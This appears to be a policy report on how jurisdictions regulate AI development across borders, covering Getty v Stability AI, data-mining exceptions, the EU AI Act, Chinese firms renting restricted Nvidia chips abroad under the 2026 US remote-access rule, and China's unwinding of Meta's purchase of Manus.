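In December 2025 Smith let Getty appeal on the import claim because it raised a new point of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal.

Smith found that people in the UK had downloaded the later versions many times, perhaps millions. Stability also offered the model through DreamStudio, a website that ran on servers abroad, and Getty accepted that using DreamStudio imported nothing because no copy of the model reached the user. The most capable American models are available only through such hosted services, so their developers would escape the import rule even if Getty won completely in the Court of Appeal.

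A Munich court took a different view of what a model contains in *GEMA v OpenAI*, holding in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce in response to simple prompts. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) contrasts this ruling with the English judgment. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion had memorised its photographs. If a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy, a country can object to that copy on its own territory, wherever the training took place. This would help the owners of memorised works, but not people whose work merely contributed to patterns the model learned.

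A developer that trains abroad must also obey the law there. Getty is suing Stability in the United States as well, and said it would use the English court's findings of fact in the American case, according to the law firm Travers Smith. American law has no specific exception for data mining, and courts decide case by case whether copying is "fair use", which leaves developers at substantial risk. In 2025 a judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

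### Countries that permit data mining

Some states have tried to remove that uncertainty with data-mining exceptions, which let people copy works for computer analysis without the copyright owner's permission. The exceptions in Japan, Singapore and the EU all cover commercial AI training, but they differ in how much control they leave to the owner.

| | In force | Can the owner opt out? | Main limits |
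|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2019 | No | The purpose must not be to enjoy the work itself, and the copying must not unreasonably harm the owner |
| Singapore | 2021 | No, and a contract cannot exclude the exception | The developer must have lawful access to the work |
| EU | 2021 | Yes, except against research and heritage institutions doing scientific research | The developer must have lawful access to the work |

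Singapore does not let contracts exclude the exception, which matters because many websites' terms of use forbid data mining. In the EU, owners who publish work online can opt out with a machine-readable notice, and commercial developers must then get permission. Member states had to write the EU exception into national law by June 2021, and their courts are still working out how it applies. On 17 December 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on a stock photographer's claim against LAION, the non-profit behind the 5.85-billion-image dataset, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Lower courts sided with LAION.

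There is no good evidence that any of these exceptions changed where companies train models. Japan's has been in force for almost eight years, yet most of the largest known training runs have taken place in the United States, under the less predictable fair-use rule. OpenAI's opening of a Tokyo office in 2024 does not show that it trains models there. Access to chips, electricity and capital probably matters more to a developer than a copyright exception. But a small effect would be hard to detect, because developers rarely disclose where they train.

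### Rules that apply where the product is sold or used

A government can avoid the problem in Getty's case by regulating the sale of a model instead of the copying. Article 2 of the AI Act covers any developer that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if it has no office there. Supplying a model free of charge counts as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity.

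The article also covers a foreign company whose system produces output that people use in the EU. Suppose a bank in Milan sends job applications to a contractor in India, which uses software to rank the candidates and sends back a list. The software never enters the EU, but the contractor and the software's supplier can still fall under the Act. The British import rule did not apply to DreamStudio because no copy of the model crossed the border, but that would not exempt a system from the AI Act.

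Article 53 applies this approach to copyright. A developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, respecting owners' opt-outs. The article does not mention where the model is trained, but Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, states that the duty applies wherever the copying for training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in the EU from lower copyright standards elsewhere. A developer that trained a model in Tokyo, where owners cannot opt out, would therefore have to respect European opt-outs to sell it in Paris.

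A recital has no binding force of its own. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but not to contradict the text of an article. A developer could argue that EU copyright law does not apply to copying in Japan, so a policy of complying with that law need not cover such copying. The Commission could reply that Article 53 creates a separate duty, which begins when the developer sells the model, and that the duty to respect opt-outs would be nearly useless if it did not cover training abroad. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the article better, but the courts have not settled the question.

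Even on that reading, Article 53 gives copyright owners less than Getty wanted. It requires a policy, not a licence for each work, and the Commission enforces it. A photographer cannot use it to claim damages for copying in Japan.

The EU's Code of Practice helps developers show that they comply with the Act. Its copyright chapter asks them to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should not visit, and to avoid known piracy sites. The Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, therefore overstate the requirement when they write that foreign companies must follow the whole Code to gain access to the EU market. They also point out that nobody monitors training data for copyright compliance in real time, so enforcement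 depends on finding violations afterwards.

Regulators can check a model's answers more easily than its training. An adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing responses from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. If the court agrees, Google will have a reason to prevent such responses no matter where it trained Gemini.

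California also has laws that apply based on where the user is, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its headquarters or a data centre to Nevada. Since January 2026, a developer that makes a generative AI system available to Californians has had to publish a summary of the data it used for training. Another law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to users in the state to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

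A market-access rule can cover how a seller made the product. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and most of the affected farms are in other states. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. Inspectors can visit a farm and measure its pens, but to check how a developer trained a model, a regulator has to rely largely on the developer's records.

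### Products held back from the EU

A developer can still avoid a market-access rule by staying out of the market. Several companies have kept AI products out of the EU, usually for a limited time.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Arrival in the EU | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | None |
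| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Licence still excluded EU companies in April 2025 | "Unpredictable" regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law |
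| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

Six of the seven products arrived, the quickest in under three months and the slowest after about a year and a half. Google added privacy information and controls before it launched Bard in the EU, and Meta at first offered an assistant that it had not trained on European users' data. In both cases the threat of exclusion worked much as it does in a port, where an owner repairs a ship to get it released.

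The companies mostly blamed these delays on data protection law or the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires Apple, among others, to make its devices work with rivals' products. Apple was campaigning against that law, so it had a reason to blame it. The AI Act was not the main reason for the delays. Its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all but one of the products had launched elsewhere, and Sora was also late in the UK, which has no equivalent of the Act.

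A developer that withholds a product from a market gives up all the revenue the product would have earned there, which is equivalent to setting p (the chance of losing the market) at 1 in the relocation inequality. A company can afford this for one feature of a phone it continues to sell, but withholding its main product costs much more. None of the seven cases shows that a company moved its training.

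### Harms that market access does not prevent

Rules that apply only once a model is sold may come too late to prevent some harms. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company in Texas could therefore train a dangerous model and use it only for its own research without any duty under the Act. If thieves copied the weights, or the model attacked other computers during a test, the harm could reach Europe even though the model had never been sold there.

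The prospect of a later sale gives the EU some influence over training. The Code's safety chapter calls for developers to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, but a company has reason to keep the necessary records from the start only if it plans to sell in Europe.

Freely downloadable models are also difficult to control because the developer cannot recall the copies. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the versions of Stable Diffusion in Getty's case, but this did not delete the copies on users' computers. Meta's licence forbids companies based in the EU to use certain Llama models, but a European can get the same files from someone who has already downloaded them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the developer's duties. That company may know little about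 the training data and cannot change how the developer tested the model. An individual who runs the model for private purposes has no duties under the Act.

Excluding a developer from a market is least effective when the developer does not need that market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that let anyone use them, so Italians could still download the model and run it on their own machines.

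## Chinese AI developers renting restricted chips abroad

DeepSeek could ignore an Italian regulator because it did not need Italian customers, but Chinese developers find it much harder to ignore the United States because they want American-designed chips, above all Nvidia's, to train their models. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to ship the most advanced of these chips to China. But until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in a data centre in Indonesia or Japan, and some of China's largest technology companies reportedly did.

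These export controls are one country's security policy, not a standard that several states agreed on, but they still show how quickly the use of compute can move when a rule covers one place and not another.

### Why renting was lawful

US export rules apply when goods, software or technology cross a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces these rules, concluded in January 2009 that they did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

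That position suited goods that are dangerous when the wrong people possess them. But the United States restricts AI chips because of the computing they do, and a customer can get nearly all of that computing over a network. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need the physical chip, but that remote access is more than sufficient for training frontier models.

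The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls a year after the bureau introduced them. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer took delivery. A Shanghai company could therefore no longer have 2,000 chips sent to its Singapore subsidiary without a licence. But an Indonesian operator could buy the chips, install them near Jakarta and rent them to the Shanghai company, whose engineers would log in from China. The chips would never enter China, and the operator would still own them. According to Tan, the Shanghai company could even have rented chips inside the United States.

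Smuggling differs from renting because it involves taking chips into China without a licence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. If the suspicion is correct, American inspectors can no longer reach those chips, whereas rented chips stay in a known building and their owner has a reason to cooperate because it hopes to buy more.

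### Who rented, and how anyone knows

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's leading-edge Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. A month later Tencent, the owner of WeChat, was revealed as the customer in a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. Alibaba and ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in other Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tan, who does not say how many chips they used.

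The evidence for these deals varies. The Japanese provider, Tokyo-listed Datasection, told investors about large contracts without naming Tencent. Unnamed people identified Tencent to reporters as the customer. The accounts of Alibaba's and ByteDance's training also come from unnamed people, and the INF Tech figure comes from press reporting, not a company filing. Tan also mentions at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Reporters found them through public tender documents, which show what an organisation wanted but not always what it got.

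Tencent and Alibaba have since publicly confirmed part of this. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Chinese companies would have less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China", according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba warned that new American rules could affect its plans for data centres abroad. Neither company said how many chips were involved.

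Estimates of the total are rougher still. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that chips in overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Tan expects much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it under five- to seven-year contracts. Developers can start using a foreign data centre quickly once it is built, but these contracts suggest that they do not plan to move again soon.

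### Two years of hesitation

In its last days, the Biden administration took a limited step against chip rental with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, and introduced a new control on the weights of some AI models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

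Abandoning the Diffusion Rule also left companies unsure whether an older rule still required a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that it did, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* adds that nobody knew how many chips companies had exported during the year of uncertainty. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips, and it did not stop Chinese companies from renting others.

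Congress has considered a more direct remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote access and so let the bureau regulate chip rental both abroad and in the United States. One version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. A revised bill, sponsored by the Republican Mike Lawler, has also passed the House but has not become law.

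Meanwhile, the administration was loosening controls on shipments. In January 2026 it changed how it reviewed licence applications to sell some chips to China itself, and required customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). It approved some sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind Blackwell.

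The bureau finally restricted rental on 16 November 2026, under a rule it did not write. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Unlike the governments that delayed Basel III for fear of losing business to one another, the US government seems to have hesitated to enforce its own rule because it feared damaging a trade truce.

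### How the November rule works

The new rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent to Chinese companies, but does not treat the rental itself as an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The bureau decides each application case by case. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but the US also claims legal authority over goods made abroad with American technology, so the bureau can decide whether a Malaysian company may buy a server built in Taiwan.

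A data centre that starts providing significant compute to Chinese customers after its chips arrive needs a licence for that change of use too. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that data centres count together if a network links them so that they work as one. The headquarters test depends on where a company has its headquarters, which it can sometimes change, as the AI company Manus did when it moved from China to Singapore.

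"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which measures a chip's peak speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to about 760 H100s. A B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. By this measure, INF Tech's chips total roughly seven times the threshold and Tencent's 45 times.

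The American threshold can be judged against the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform that many, while Tencent's 15,000 B200s would need about nine days. The American threshold therefore allows enough computing power for research and for adapting existing models, but not for training a competitive new one in a reasonable time.

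The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, whoever the data centre's customers are: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt as long as the bureau receives the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Exempt companies still need a licence to rent significant compute to Chinese companies. A separate exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that shops and social networks show their users.

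| Transaction | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping advanced chips to China | Licence | Licence |
| Selling them to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Licence, with doubts from May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence |
| Supplying a Japanese data centre that rents 15,000 B200s to a Chinese developer | No licence | Licence |
| Supplying a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | No licence | Licence |
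| Renting out chips inside the United States | No licence | No licence |

The last row shows the main gap. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover a sale to a data centre in Virginia. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign rental would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States, and recommended closing both routes at once. Doing so would probably take an act of Congress.

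Under its own text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Morrison Foerster confirms that it was published on 19 November, though Tang reported for the Associated Press on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January, and the bureau may still revise the rule.

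The rule also contains statements about whether some earlier rental arrangements were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these statements significant but contestable. Most accounts before November, including Tan's, treated rental as plainly legal.

### The first weeks

Lau told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models. A listed company has little reason to invent such a setback, so the statement is fairly good evidence that the rule matters.

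The other early evidence is weaker because it comes from one firm and covers about two weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises figures from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. The firm counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused related loans. Some of the delayed business may resume once the bureau grants licences.

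SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train their models in China and use foreign data centres mainly for running them. If that happens, training, the most sensitive work, will move again, this time to China, where American officials cannot inspect it.

### The case for control and the objections

Supporters of restricting rental see little point in stopping a chip at the Chinese border if a Chinese company can still use it from Shanghai, and Lawler has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in the controls. They also argue that rental helps Chinese developers catch up with American ones who have invested billions. Nvidia replies that foreign developers who build on American chips become dependent on them. A developer can depend on Nvidia and still compete with OpenAI, so both arguments could be true.

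One objection to restricting rental is that the United States would lose information about what Chinese developers are doing. American law lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies, so a Chinese developer that rents from one may reveal its progress. But Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries for that reason, and a developer that rents from an Indonesian operator has already avoided much of this surveillance. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for allowing rental inside the United States, which the November rule does not restrict.

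Critics also worried about wasting leverage. Tan argues that Washington can cut off rental only once, and that doing so early gives up a threat that might be worth more later. It also invites retaliation. When the United States extended its export controls in 2025 to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers depend on. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. This suggests the "only once" claim is too strong, because a government can trade a control away after imposing it. But the risk of retaliation is real. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the bureau announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

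The rule also requires cloud providers to identify their customers, including indirect owners. As Liberia's aircraft register showed, a company's name can reveal little about who owns it. The US Government Accountability Office has found that checking hardware shipments already strains the bureau's resources, so most of this work will fall on the providers. The threshold makes the work easier because a provider should know its large customers well. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a customer renting 760 H100s pays about $13 million a year. The exemption for recommender systems makes the work harder because providers must also know what the chips are used for, which they generally say they do not monitor.

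The countries that host the data centres have their own complaint, which is that they stand to lose revenue because of a foreign government's decision about facilities on their soil. The exemption for American companies adds to the complaint, since an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. Washington has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. So far the hosts have been cautious. Malaysia's trade ministry, commenting on the smuggling allegations just before the rule came out, said the country would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls".

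In the longer run, operators might buy Chinese chips, which come without American conditions. This is the most serious objection, because it would also weaken every later control. Chinese manufacturers currently have too few AI chips to export many, and James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, says Chinese AI firms still depend heavily on Nvidia's best chips. But Beijing was already pressing its companies to use domestic chips before November, and Alibaba announced a new chip of its own in September. The rule will probably speed up this change and slow Chinese progress in the meantime.

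### Chip supply and safety rules

In the relocation inequality, a Chinese developer's saving, S, was the value of chips it could not buy at home. Access to those chips may decide whether its next model is competitive. The cost of moving, M, was low because another company had already paid for the building and hardware. The developer's headquarters and most of its engineers stayed in China, under Chinese law.

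Developers could therefore also train abroad to avoid a safety rule that applied only where training took place. It is less clear that they would, because these companies went abroad for scarce hardware, and none of the evidence suggests that they were avoiding a safety requirement. Testing a model or reporting an incident is much less of a burden than doing without the best chips, so developers would have less reason to leave. China could also apply such a rule to its own companies wherever they rented chips, just as a banking supervisor can examine a group's business worldwide.

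The United States can also enforce its rules by refusing a data centre its next delivery of chips. Ships and banks face a different kind of enforcement, such as a port refusing a ship entry. For the data centre's operator, V is therefore the value of its future chip supply rather than the value of a market for its services. An operator that cannot buy newer chips soon has an outdated data centre, so it has a strong reason to comply even though no American inspector can close it down. In principle, Washington could add safety conditions to chip licences and so apply them to training in countries with no AI law.

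This power has limits. Chips already delivered will keep working if the operator defies the US government, much as Russia kept flying the aircraft it had leased. The power also belongs to a single government, which changed course on these controls several times in under two years. And it lasts only while operators have no good alternative to American chips, and Chinese manufacturers are trying to provide one.

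## Manus: an AI company that moved from China to Singapore

The Chinese developers that rented chips abroad kept their headquarters and most of their engineers at home. Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore in 2025 and then sold itself to Meta. Four months later, China ordered the parties to undo the sale, although the buyer was American and the seller Singaporean.

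### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, who had started a software company in Wuhan around 2015, set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Its engineers built the early version of Manus, according to a chronology by a Chinese disputes lawyer published on the legal site Chambers. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. By mid-2025 the group also had a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, though the lawyer could not find the holding company's name in public records.

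Manus released its AI agent in March 2025, by invitation only. A user gives it a task, such as analysing a company's shares, and it plans the steps and carries them out with little supervision. Chinese state media and Wuhan's government hailed Manus as "the next DeepSeek".

That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus and took a seat on its board. By the middle of the year Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore. It also closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan and blocked users in China. Zhang writes that 40 of 120 employees moved to Singapore and the company laid off the rest, but according to press reports cited by Chambers, most of the staff in China moved. In December Manus reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and recurring revenue of over $100 million a year.

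### Why it moved

The best-documented motive for the move is access to American investment. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems. Manus moved almost immediately after the Treasury questioned Benchmark's investment in it, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). US officials judge how Chinese a company is partly by where it has its headquarters, earns its revenue and spends its money. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an American research group, argues that Manus restructured itself to pass those tests. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business publication, also attributed the move to US investment limits and to better access to foreign markets.

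According to the Internet Governance Project, Manus itself said that it had always been an international company and that it wanted to avoid foreign restrictions and use American models such as Anthropic's Claude. This explanation is plausible, because an agent's performance depends heavily on the model it runs on, but Manus offered it while defending itself against critics in China.

There is no good evidence that Manus moved to get chips. At the time, Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips abroad without moving their headquarters.

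The evidence that Manus wanted to escape Chinese oversight is also weak. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, infers in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the restructuring looked to Chinese officials like an attempt to evade their rules, but an inference about officials' suspicions is not evidence of what the founders intended. Semafor reported that Manus got Beijing's approval for the move, which a company fleeing its regulators would be unlikely to seek.

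Manus therefore seems to have been avoiding an American rule more than a Chinese one. The American rule applied to Chinese companies, so Manus tried to become a non-Chinese company. In the relocation inequality, its saving, S, was access to American investors and eventually an American buyer. Nothing suggests that the saving included relief from a safety standard.

### The sale and the order

Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. The parties never disclosed the price, but Fortune (2025) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report of more than $2 billion. Meta said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its operations in China. The sale closed in December, according to the law firm O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), so China would have to reverse a completed deal.

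On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. On 25 March two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, met in Beijing with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. Asia Times reported that China then barred them from leaving the country. The *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Chambers, described official guidance not to travel rather than a formal ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

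The NDRC's security review office prohibited the purchase on 27 April and told the parties to withdraw it. The order was a single line, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). It gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal against such decisions. *The Manus Decision*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), describes this as the first publicly confirmed case in which China used the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

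Meta maintained that the purchase had complied fully with the law, but it carried out the order. In early June it cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus told some users, in *A Note to Our Users* (2026), that it would delete the data they had generated since the day of the sale, though they could back it up first.

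Manus became independent again on 1 September, under its original founders. Three earlier investors, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), had bought it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). On 8 October its parent company announced that it had raised more than US$500 million (S$639 million). AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that the Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round and that the same three investors took part. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the reported valuation as $4 billion. Manus had moved to Singapore to meet the conditions for American capital, but it now depends largely on Chinese investors.

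In June, Manus was considering changing its legal home again by becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). It is unclear whether the company did so, or whether Xiao and Ji are now free to travel.

### The legal claim

China's Foreign Investment Law applies to investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" inside China. Under review rules in force since 2021, officials can examine a purchase that gives a foreigner control of a business in fields such as key technologies or important internet services. If they prohibit a purchase that has already happened, the parties must restore the situation that existed before it. These rules were difficult for China to apply to Meta's purchase because Meta had bought a Singapore company, which does not look like an investment inside China.

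The analysis on Chambers suggests that officials may have got round this by treating Manus as a single project that began in China and continued in Singapore with much the same product, technology and team. On this reading, buying the Singapore company was an indirect way of buying the Chinese project. The argument relies partly on the order's phrase "the Manus project", where one might expect a company's name. This evidence is weak, at least in English, because the state news agency's version, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), has "the Manus acquisition project", which could simply mean the deal.

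China could point to several links to Manus. The founders and core engineers came from China and had developed the technology there. The Beijing company that employed them was a more conventional legal connection, and Xiao still owned 28% of it in early 2025. If that company transferred technology or other assets to Singapore, it was a Chinese company acting in China, which Chinese law plainly covers. Zhou adds that Manus's systems reportedly relied on a lot of data connected to China, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) mentioned local infrastructure.

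The case against Manus under China's technology export law is open to doubt. Zhou lists export controls first among China's likely concerns. But the Chambers analysis points out that the entry for AI interfaces in China's export catalogue covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and the country's minority languages. The commerce ministry never announced a finding that Manus had broken this or any other rule.

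The United States had made a similar claim over TikTok, whose Chinese-founded parent, ByteDance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. It passed a law that forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business. In January 2026 that business moved to a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The American claim had a firmer basis, since TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States and ByteDance had bought an American company, Musical.ly, to build the business. Congress also published its reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

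Manus, by contrast, had shut its Chinese offices and turned Chinese users away. A market-access rule stops applying to a firm that leaves the market, but a company cannot change where its technology was first developed. If that origin is enough to give China jurisdiction, it is hard to say when a company that has left the country is free of it. The analysis on Chambers, which is otherwise sympathetic to China's position, accepts that nobody can tell in advance how much connection to China is enough.

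### Why Meta and Manus complied

An order from Beijing has no force of its own in Singapore or California, but China had at least two other forms of leverage over the parties.

The Chinese government had leverage over both the founders and Meta. Xiao and Ji still travelled to Beijing when officials wanted to see them, even after the headquarters moved, and once there they were within the government's reach. Meta's business with China brings in billions of dollars of advertising revenue a year, and Semafor suggests that Meta did not want to put this at risk. Meta has not given its reasons, so outsiders cannot say which source of leverage mattered more.

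The other governments involved did not resist. Singapore said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to Caixin. Washington said almost nothing, perhaps because some American officials had also disliked the deal, as Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* suggests.

Manus moved its offices and operational control in a few months, helped by a Singapore company that already existed. It could not move its buyer's Chinese revenue, and its founders remained exposed to the Chinese state. The result might have been different if the founders had stayed out of China and the buyer had earned nothing there, so the case doesn't show that a home state can always recall a company that leaves.

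### Whether "Singapore-washing" is over

Critics call such moves "Singapore-washing", which AFP's *How China block of AI deal could stop ‘Singapore-washing’* describes as basing a Chinese start-up in Singapore or elsewhere to distance it from Beijing. Many investors concluded from the order that a Chinese founder could no longer move to Singapore and then sell to an American technology giant. Zhang was already sceptical in January, before the order, calling Manus's restructuring "legal cosplay".

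Others blame the way Manus and Meta handled the deal. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that relocation is supposed to be a deliberate change in how a company operates, not a last-minute step. Manus agreed to the sale less than six months after leaving China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called the deal "quite bold" and thought anyone in the business should have foreseen Beijing's anger.

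These views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about selling a company and the other is about moving it. China apparently accepted Manus's move and intervened only when a large American company bought it. A social media account affiliated with state television described the review as limited to defined sectors, according to Asia Times, and Chinese commentators said Beijing did not want to discourage companies from expanding abroad. But the claim that a slower, more careful company could have completed the same sale is untested. Shein, the fashion retailer that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2021, is not a test of it because Shein did not sell itself to an American rival.

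Some Chinese AI companies have since become more cautious. Semafor, citing The Information, reported that Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering dismantling their overseas holding structures. *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026) notes that another start-up distanced itself from American business after official warnings. Bloomberg reported in April that China had told promising AI companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it.

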